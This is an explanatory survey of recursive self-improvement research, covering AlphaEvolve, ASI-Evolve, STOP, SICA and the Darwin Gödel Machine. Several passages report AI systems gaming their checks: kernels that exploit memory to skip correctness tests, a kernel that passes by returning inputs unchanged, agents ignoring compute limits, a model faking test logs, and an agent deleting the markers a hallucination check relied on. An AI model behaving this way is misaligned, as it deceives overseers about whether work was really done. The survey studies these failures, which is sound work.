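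The author named two results that would disprove the theory. The first was sustained, faster-than-exponential improvement in any area where tools help to improve themselves, such as programming tools or chip design. The second was a fast, practical method for solving every problem whose answers are easy to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible. When the author asked what would disprove the opposing theory, one commenter suggested building a roughly human-level AI and seeing whether the world as we know it ended within a year.

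*New report* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces a 40,000-word paper on what an investment in thinking yields, whether the yield can be used to increase intelligence, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively. Yudkowsky also argues that evolution kept enlarging the human brain, which suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, probably because the wiring was improving. This would be evidence against a general law of diminishing returns, but it concerns only evolution, which couldn't redesign its own method of search.

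### Limits on how good a program can be

Another argument from 2013 was based on Scott's measurements of how slowly compilers had improved. If decades of research had achieved so little, an AI might gain just as little from optimising its own code.

The best reply is that Scott kept the source code the same, while someone rewriting a program can also choose better algorithms. In simulations of fluids that conduct electricity, doing so had produced speedups closer to a thousandfold. The first highly capable AI will probably use many new algorithms that nobody has had time to refine, so it may gain a lot from improving them. The argument from compilers works only for a system that can't change its algorithms. Researchers can check whether it applies by measuring how much of a system's improvement comes from better compilation and how much from better algorithms.

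A more general version of the argument is that, for any fixed task and machine, no program can be more than 100% efficient, so a program that is already 25% efficient can double its speed at most twice. There is also no method that can always find the most efficient program, for the same reason that no compiler can always produce the smallest one.

Both statements are true, but neither shows how close today's programs are to the ceiling. If a program runs at a millionth of the best possible speed, its speed can double about 20 times. An improver also only needs to find a better program, not the best one. Testing the argument would require estimates of the best possible speed for particular tasks. These exist for some simple tasks, but not for anything like AI research.

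Yampolskiy also wrote in 2015 that a few tasks leave nothing to improve. Researchers worked out perfect play for checkers in 2007, and no amount of intelligence can better it. Other problems have no general solution, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can do. Yudkowsky accepted that such limits exist, but thought they could be too far above human ability to affect his forecast.

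### A 2012 design for an optimiser that optimises itself

Most of these arguments were about systems that nobody had described in detail. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* (jacobt, 2012), also on LessWrong, gives a design with code. The AI was meant to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, including the problem of writing a better version of itself.

Each training problem comes with a program that scores answers from 0 to 1. One example asks for numbers from the list 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9 that add up to 0. The answer 4, 5, −3, −6 gets a score of 1. The optimiser also loses a small amount for every step of computation it uses. The design then scores a whole optimiser like this:

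score = average performance − complexity penalty × length of the compressed code

Without the penalty, the winning optimiser could overfit by storing the best known answer to every training problem. It would then be useless on new problems.

Suppose the current optimiser has an average performance of 0.60 and a length of 2,000 units, and the penalty is 0.0001 per unit. Its score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A candidate with an average of 0.63 and a length of 2,400 scores 0.39, so the system rejects it despite its better performance. A candidate with an average of 0.62 and a length of 2,100 scores 0.41, so it replaces the current optimiser.

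The system finds candidates by running the optimiser on the problem of writing an optimiser with a high score. The optimiser starts with a limit of a million steps. If it finds nothing better than itself, the limit doubles and it tries again. If it succeeds, the new optimiser replaces it immediately and the limit resets to a million.

| Part | Can the system change it? |
|---|---|
| The training problems and their scoring programs | No |
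| The optimiser | Yes |
| The formula that scores optimisers, including the complexity penalty | No |
| The loop that runs the optimiser and replaces it | No |

People write the first optimiser and can submit improved versions, which have to pass the same test. The optimiser can't see its own source code when it writes a replacement, so it has to start again from the scoring formula each time and loses whatever made the present version good. The author suggested allowing edits to the existing code, but didn't know how to score an optimiser for making them.

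The replacement rule is greedy, so it accepts any immediate improvement but never a temporary loss. The author relied on this for safety, since a system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to make long-term plans. One commenter objected that the same rule would trap the system at a local optimum. The author replied that the optimiser would eventually find any better version by trying everything, and that what mattered was how long this would take and whether the result would work on new problems. For all but small programs, trying everything would take far too long, as Massalin's search for short machine-code programs shows.

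Other commenters said that the proposal assumed the hardest part, a first optimiser good enough to write better optimisers. The author admitted leaving this unspecified because it was so difficult. One commenter doubted that any existing machine-learning method could fill this role. A powerful enough first optimiser might also have aims of its own, or produce a successor that improved itself by some other route, and the greedy rule would then offer little protection.

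The author also considered what would happen if the scoring had a bug. The optimiser might learn to trigger it instead of solving problems, as EURISKO's H59 did when it assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. The author proposed disconnecting the system from the internet while it ran, which would limit the damage but wouldn't correct the score.

The design's central assumption is that an optimiser that does well on the training problems will also be good at writing optimisers. The author thought this more likely if some of the training problems involved writing programs. An experimenter could test this assumption by having the first optimiser and a later replacement each search for a successor, with the same number of steps, and scoring the successors on problems left out of training. In 2012 nobody had a first optimiser good enough to make this test worthwhile. STOP, a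 system from 2023, used a language model to supply one.

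## Algorithm search that speeds up AI training (2022 to 2026)

Genetic search edits programs at random, and most of the results are useless. A language model trained on large amounts of code tends to propose edits that a programmer might try. From 2023, researchers replaced random mutation with language models but kept the population of programs, automatic scoring and selection. In 2025 Google DeepMind used such a system to speed up the training of the language model that was proposing the edits.

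### From games to language models

DeepMind's work on this began with matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the computation in training a neural network. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind trained AlphaTensor to find such methods by repeatedly playing a game in which the goal was to use as few multiplications as possible. It found a method for 4 × 4 matrices that takes 47, but only works in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

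AlphaDev (2023) played a similar game with machine instructions. Like Massalin's superoptimizer, it looked for shorter sequences that did the same job. It found faster routines for sorting very short lists, and LLVM's developers added them to their C++ library.

Both systems had to learn their game from scratch, whereas FunSearch, also from 2023, started with a language model that could already write code. The model wrote new versions of a single short function, an evaluator scored them, and the best ones went into later prompts. FunSearch needed millions of samples from the model, and a larger model didn't help.

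DeepMind announced its successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file and that thousands of samples from the language model are enough. It also works better with a stronger language model, so improving the model can improve the search.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return several scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

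1. It takes a parent program from its database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any instructions or background the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of an exact piece of the existing code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program, and stores the program with its scores.

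The first version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate most of the candidates and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. A full evaluation may involve training a neural network, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. To save time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and run the harder ones only on programs that pass.

If AlphaEvolve always chose the highest-scoring parent, it could easily get stuck at a local optimum. The database therefore draws on two older methods for keeping a population varied. One keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and the other divides the population into islands that evolve mostly separately.

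An edit from AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication shows the advantage of a language model over random mutation. AlphaEvolve was improving a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers. The model replaced the program's adjustment rule with one that has an extra setting, called weight decay, and added a range of values for that setting in a different part of the file. The first change alone would have crashed the program and the second alone would have done nothing, so a random mutation would have had to make both at once.

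After 15 such rounds of edits, the program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve had therefore improved a program that itself searches for improvements, as in Schmidhuber's meta-evolution. It also evolved search programs for many of the other mathematical problems in the paper. Each new search program had a limited time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs made large gains from poor starting points, and later ones specialised in refining answers that were already good.

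While AlphaEvolve runs, its language models, main cycle and evaluator stay fixed. But the language models can also write instructions for future prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues ran the search for multiplication methods with this feature turned off, which is close to a control in which the improver stays fixed, and the search did worse. It also did worse when they used only a small language model, or when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the best programs so far.

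### Results on Google's systems

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve looked for a better formula for ranking the machines that could take a given job. If the job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the winning formula is:

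score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 8 processors and 10 GB free, so c is 0.25, m is 0.8 and the score is about −4.6. Borg places the job on A. Placing it on B would have left 6 processors with only 2 GB of memory between them.

AlphaEvolve developed the formula in a simulator, using records of past workloads. Google then tested it on more recent workloads before adopting it everywhere. On average, it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The formula can't cause an invalid assignment, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable.

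The result most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement is that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a specialised chip, and this one multiplies matrices. It divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the size. The engineers used half of a collection of matrix shapes from real use to develop the rule and the other half to test it. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule that experts had written, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The improvement came only from the tiling, not from the 48-multiplication method.

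AlphaEvolve also edited code that a compiler had already optimised for computing attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. One attention kernel ran 32% faster, and the steps before and after it ran 15% faster. AlphaEvolve checked each edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The speedup was in running a finished model on graphics chips (GPUs), so it isn't part of the 1% saving in training. Novikov and colleagues suggest adding such discoveries to compilers, which would let one code-optimising tool improve another.

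The chip-design result was smaller. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). Engineers accepted the change, but tools used later in the design process had independently found the same saving.

### What a 1% saving can do

In February 2025, Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, predicted that the gains from AI-written kernels would compound as smarter systems wrote better kernels, making their successors cheaper and faster to train. AlphaEvolve's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect.

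Amdahl's law also covers partial speedups. If one part of a job takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then:

fraction of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

For the kernel, s is 1.23, so 1 − 1/s is 0.187. The saving was 0.01, which gives:

p = 0.01/0.187 ≈ 0.053

The kernel had therefore taken about 5% of training time, though the 1% is probably rounded, so the true share could be from 3% to 8%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. The kernel's share also shrinks as it gets faster, so another 23% speedup would save about 0.8% of training time, and a third about 0.7%.

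Suppose Google uses the saving to train the next Gemini for 1% longer, and this lets AlphaEvolve find savings that are 1% larger. A search that would have cut training time by 1% then cuts it by 1.01%, so the reinvestment ratio k is about 0.01. This estimate is probably too high, since 1% more training improves a language model very little. On the same assumption, k would reach 1 only if one round of search doubled the speed of training.

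Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes "on the order of months". If each round of that loop took three months and cut training time by another 1%, training speed would double in about 17 years, close to Proebsting's half-joking estimate for compilers.

But the 1% came from a single kernel. If AlphaEvolve found 30 such savings in a round, training would become about 35% faster, and k would be about 0.35. Whether this is possible depends on how many parts of the training code can still be improved.

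The estimate also leaves out engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising the kernel from several months to days, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks. Either way, the saving is much larger than 1%, but it applies to only one of the many jobs involved in building a model. As a next step, Novikov and colleagues propose training the next Gemini on AlphaEvolve's results, so that it can produce similar ideas without a long search. This might raise k more than faster kernels would, since it would improve the quality of the edits as well as the speed of training.

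### The first year of use

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published in May, describes how Google has extended AlphaEvolve to more of its own systems. Engineers now regularly use the tool to design the next generation of TPUs, which will include a circuit it designed. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. It cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and it suggested compiler optimisations that made software take up nearly 9% less space. The report doesn't give a new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the 1% reduction has grown.

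Some outside users report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed at which it trains one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its molecular models about four times as fast to train and to run. If every round at Google doubled training speed, k would be 1 on the assumption above. But Google's engineers had probably tuned Gemini's training far more thoroughly than Klarna had tuned its own, and Klarna's result is evidence only of the gain possible in a first round.

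Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Customers still have to provide a starting program and an evaluator, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes, which is too fast for a person to judge each one.

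Writing the evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid answers. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in an entry to a 2026 kernel-writing contest. People chose the objective, the tests and the rule for accepting changes, and the agents searched within those limits. People also switched to a different language model when progress stalled.

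Other developers soon built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source ones: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. The method therefore doesn't depend on anything available only to Google.

### Searching for better ways to train

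ASI-Evolve, an open-source system from Shanghai (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), searches for changes that improve the trained model itself, whereas a faster kernel leaves the model unchanged. It adds two main parts to the usual cycle: a store of notes from the research literature, which the language model consults before it designs an experiment, and an analyser, which reads the full results and writes a short report for later rounds.

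The first task was to design a form of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention only doubles the work, but is usually less accurate. ASI-Evolve started from a human design called DeltaNet and ran for 1,773 rounds. It tested new designs on models with about 20 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then retested the promising ones at 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 across 16 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong human design. The weakest of the five scored 51.11, below Mamba2.

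The second task was to clean up text for training. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.13 on 18 tests after training on the cleaned text, compared with 40.17 on the original. Much of the gain came from questions about specialised knowledge, and some other scores fell. Training on DCLM, the best alternative collection prepared by people, gave 42.42, so the gain over it was less than half as large.

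The third task was to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. In 300 rounds, ASI-Evolve found ten algorithms that beat the standard one, GRPO, on a small model. Three also gave clear improvements on a model with 14 billion parameters. The best raised that model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 20% to 31.67%.

These gains affect what a model can do, so they could feed back into the search more strongly than a faster kernel would. But Xu and colleagues did not have the improved models take over the search, so their experiments don't measure k. The search also relied heavily on earlier human work. For the attention task, its notes came from 100 research papers. Of the 105 successful designs, about 49% drew mainly on those notes and 45% on the system's own earlier experiments, while fewer than 7% were new ideas. Among all the designs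 the system tried, a smaller share (38%) drew mainly on its own experiments, which suggests that those experiments helped.

A design that is better on paper may also run slowly. ASI-Evolve can't write optimised kernels for its designs, so a person or another tool would have to write them. Xu and colleagues warn that the designs may not match the speed of the best human ones.

### Kernel writers and faulty tests

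In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user tried the system's code and found it three times slower.

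The fault was in the evaluator. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. This can happen if a test computes the right answer first, frees the memory, and then gives the kernel the same memory for its output. A kernel that does nothing will then appear to return the right answer almost instantly. The search could not distinguish this from a real improvement, the same problem EURISKO had with H59. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later put the real gain at 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

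Sakana then built a stricter test. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how it runs each kernel from different starting states and on inputs of different sizes, and times it in several ways. Sakana also reran its improved system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for kernel writing. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 after tasks with known flaws were removed. Some kernels had passed the old tests with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

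Researchers still disagree about what counts as a correct kernel. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) re-examined 213 kernels from Sakana's original archive and failed 43 of them, or 20%. Of those 43, 37 failed at least partly because they worked only for inputs of a particular shape. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, regard this as a legitimate optimisation, much like running a program specialiser. Their view seems reasonable if the kernel's users know about the limit and stay within it.

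Zhang and colleagues object instead to kernels that work only for particular input values. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's inputs were all between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned them unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup. The new tests also use negative, larger and smaller inputs.

KernelBench also compared the kernels with an unusually slow version of PyTorch. Recent Nvidia chips have a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which programmers can turn on with one line of code, but the benchmark left it off. With the faster mode and the new tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average. None of the other six models did better.

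This result understates how useful the models are. GPT-5.5's kernels still beat PyTorch on about half the tasks, and a programmer can keep PyTorch's version for the rest. The models also couldn't time their kernels and revise them, which a search system can do. In *PACEvolve* (2026), a search with 1,000 rounds per kernel beat PyTorch on 14 of 16 tasks. Its designers had first fixed several flaws in the timing test, but they may still have used the slower version of PyTorch. Meta uses such a system, *KernelEvolve* (2025), for its own AI models. It gave speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on one production workload, and it cut development time from weeks to hours.

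Even a fair test can overstate a speedup because running times vary. Suppose PyTorch and a new kernel both really take 10 milliseconds, but PyTorch happens to take 11 when someone times it. The kernel appears 10% faster. If the tester times PyTorch again for every candidate, a search through thousands of kernels will favour those timed against a slow PyTorch run. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) therefore uses a single PyTorch time for all candidates. An error in that time still distorts the reported speedup, but it affects every candidate equally, so it doesn't change which one the search picks.

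## Language-model programs that edit their own code (2023 to 2025)

AlphaEvolve edits programs that people give it, but not the code that runs its own search. That code is a scaffold, ordinary software that prompts a language model, gives it tools and handles its output. A model that can edit other programs can also edit its scaffold, and from 2023 researchers built systems in which the model edits its scaffold but stays fixed itself.

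A better scaffold can still make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a programming task on each attempt. A scaffold that makes five independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer by running tests will succeed 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. Scaffolds also involve less obvious choices, such as what to put in the prompt and what to do after a failure. A program can search through these choices as it would through any other code.

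### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short "seed improver" that they wrote by hand. It takes a program and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. For an improver I, a scoring function u, a starting program s and a language model L, the new program is:

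s′ = I(u, s, L)

STOP scores an improver by the programs it produces. It runs the improver on a set of tasks and averages the results:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks

For example, an improver that returns programs scoring 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three tasks gets 0.7. The improver is itself a program, and it now has a scoring function, so STOP can run it on its own code:

I₁ = I₀(û, I₀, L)
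I₂ = I₁(û, I₁, L)

This continues for a set number of rounds. The loop resembles the 2012 proposal for an optimiser that writes its own replacement, but here the improver has access to the code it is replacing.

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labelled by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd. A few labels are wrong. The program has to use the examples to label new strings.

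With OpenAI's GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%. The average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, though individual runs sometimes got worse. A simple hand-written improver that used its full budget of calls scored 64.2%, so some of GPT-4's gain may have come from using more of the budget.

Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, after four rounds, on five new tasks without changing it further. It beat the seed improver on all five. On 3-SAT, which involves finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. The improver had become better at improving other programs, but this comparison doesn't show that it had become better at rewriting improvers. Zelikman and colleagues expected the two skills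 to be correlated, but noted that they need not be.

GPT-4 wrote several standard search methods into the scaffold. One version kept the three best programs so far and alternated between refining them and trying riskier changes. Others used genetic algorithms, but many of these changed characters at random, which hardly ever produces working code. The more sensible ones had the language model propose the mutations, much as AlphaEvolve later did.

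The loop also rewarded cheating. At first the seed improver's prompt described the limits on computation, but nothing enforced them. Programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. Another program returned its answers in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%.

### Whether self-application needs a minimum ability

When the same loop used weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, average scores fell over successive rounds. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained three percentage points or more. The starting score was a poor predictor of which model could improve its own scaffold. GPT-3.5 started at 65%, ahead of GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time.

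GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its strategies replaced pieces of text at random, with a small chance of changing each line. Short programs often still worked after these changes, but the improver was longer and usually broke. Other rewrites of the improver accidentally returned the original program unchanged. Such an improver does no harm, so it can be selected over worse alternatives, and then no further improvement is possible.

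These results fit the idea that a model needs some minimum ability before repeated self-editing helps. Each round starts from the improver produced by the last, so the effects of the model's edits accumulate, whether they help or harm on average. But the evidence comes from three models and one puzzle, and Zelikman and colleagues chose the wording of the seed prompt partly because it led GPT-4 to propose the most novel changes. The minimum also depends on how the loop is designed. STOP doesn't guarantee that a new improver is better than the old one. A rule that kept the old improver unless the new one did better on fresh tests would prevent much of the decline, leaving performance flat instead. Zelikman and colleagues also think a stronger seed and a larger budget might help weaker models.

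*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that the threshold is the complexity a program needs to examine its own workings, by analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-copying machines. STOP can't show whether this is correct, but of the three models given the same improver's source code, only GPT-4 improved it on average.

### A coding agent that edits itself

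STOP worked on small algorithmic puzzles. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to an agent, a scaffold that lets a model open files, run commands and act on the results. They called the system SICA. In each round, the best agent so far looks through the results of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and edits the code to make the next version. "Best" means the highest utility on a set of tasks:

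U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

SICA stops any task after 300 seconds and halves the utility score for that task. The utility formula puts a lot of weight on speed and cost. An agent that failed every task instantly and for free would score 0.5, about the same as one that solved every task but used nearly all the time and money allowed. SICA did not become an agent that fails quickly, but EURISKO once did nothing all night under a similar balance between achievement and avoiding errors.

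The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from Python projects, with hidden tests that check each solution. Robeyns and colleagues used 50 of them. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the success rate rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The path was uneven:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 17% | 14% | 38% | 27% | 47% | 27% | 53% | 51% |

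With 50 problems and a true success rate of 50%, chance would typically move a score by about 7 points. The 53% score is the highest of 16, so it probably overstates the agent's ability a little. The overall rise is too large to be due to chance.

The first agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file. SICA soon added tools that edit a few lines at a time, and in round 9 it wrote a tool that finds where the code defines a name. These improvements are useful, but the five-minute limit made them look larger than they were. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing.

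SICA improved little on mathematics and science questions. The agent could pass these to o3-mini, which averages 83% on the two tests by itself, but the whole system averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's instructions on how to reason interrupted a model that already reasoned well. They also found that early ideas influenced later ones, so a poor first suggestion could hold back a whole run. They report no fixed-improver control, so SICA's rising scores are not evidence of recursion.

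### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started their system, the DGM, with one simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
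3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all agents. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Another agent solves 30% and has no children. Its weight is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

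Each run lasted 80 rounds and produced one new agent per round. On SWE-bench Verified, a run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The success rate rose from 20% to 50%, close to the 51% that the best human-designed open-source agent scored on the same 200 problems.

The second benchmark, Polyglot, has programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 exercises that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller.

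### What the frozen improver achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison that the SICA study lacked. In one control run, the original agent made all the changes to later agents, so the improver itself never changed. In another, the system had no archive and always continued from the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always chose the best-scoring agent as the parent, as SICA does.

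| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The frozen improver achieved about 60% of the full gain on each benchmark. Editing the improver accounts for the other 40%, if the comparison is fair. This allows a rough estimate of the reinvestment ratio k. If the frozen run shows the direct gain, and the rest came from reinvesting it, then on SWE-bench Verified:

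19/(1 − k) = 30, so k ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for Polyglot gives 0.42. If the runs had finished improving and every percentage point was equally hard to gain, these figures would mean that the recursion is real but eventually levels off.

One clear advantage of the full system was that 51.3% of its new agents in the SWE-bench runs could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the improver was frozen. Its later agents were therefore more reliable editors, a real improvement in the improver. But this also gave the full run about 41 working agents to choose from, while the frozen run had only 26 and would have needed about 126 rounds to produce as many. The frozen run cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full run, so extra rounds would have been affordable. They might not have closed the gap between the two runs, because the frozen run's gains had already tapered off.

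Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's result there was not due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeats of the control runs.

The control also tests only part of the improvement process. In every version, o1 worked out what to change, following human-written instructions, and the agents only carried out its proposals. Later, in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues identified this fixed step as a limitation of the DGM. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed too.

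Removing the archive reduced performance more than freezing the improver did. Without the archive, the system's final score on Polyglot was the same as its starting score. A system that keeps only its latest agent has to build on any bad edit, which makes the next improvement harder.

### The changes the agents made

Many of the DGM's changes were ordinary software engineering. Like SICA, it replaced whole-file editing with tools that show a range of lines or replace one exact piece of text. It also made the agent check its proposed solution and start again, up to three times in all, if the solution was empty or changed only the test files. Other changes had the agent generate several solutions, use a model to choose the best, and take account of earlier failures.

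Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have discarded both.

Some of these changes also worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues switched the SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. With o3-mini, the scores were 33% and 23%. On Polyglot, which had not been used to develop it, the agent scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

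The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well. With two versions of Claude instead of o3-mini, it beat the starting agent by 1.2 and 1.3 points. Differences that small could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements generalise. Some of the Polyglot changes may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, whereas a better editing tool probably helps most models.

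### An agent that removed the check

The language model sometimes faked a record of using a tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes cases in which the model claimed to have run a program's tests and produced a log showing that they had passed, although it had never run them. The log then became part of its context, so the model continued as though its changes worked.

Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to fix this. They scored agents on three tasks, with a maximum of 2 for using tools properly and never inventing the results. To detect invented results, the scaffold added special markers to the record whenever the model actually used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. The agents had instructions not to change the markers.

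Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by improving how the scaffold detected and handled invented results. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it did so by removing the markers that the check looked for from the record, without fixing the fault.

The scoring code was outside the agents' reach, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden it from them. They report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. But the check depended on records the agents produced, so an agent could defeat it without touching the scoring code. Lenat's remedy for EURISKO, protecting the scoring code, would not have been enough. The researchers found the problem by reading the history of code changes in the archive.

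### Why a good agent may have poor descendants

SICA and the DGM both treat a high benchmark score as a sign that an agent will produce good successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score that any of its descendants reached. The correlations for the scores used by SICA and the DGM ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 across two benchmarks. Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for only 7–20% of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

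Their alternative, the Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tests that every member of the clade has passed and divides by the number they have taken:

clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 and 5 of 10. Its clade score is 15/30, or 0.5. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two children pass 7 each, so its clade score is 18/30, or 0.6. A greedy system would edit A, whereas the HGM would usually edit B. The choice is partly random, and clades with few tests are chosen more often than their scores alone would suggest.

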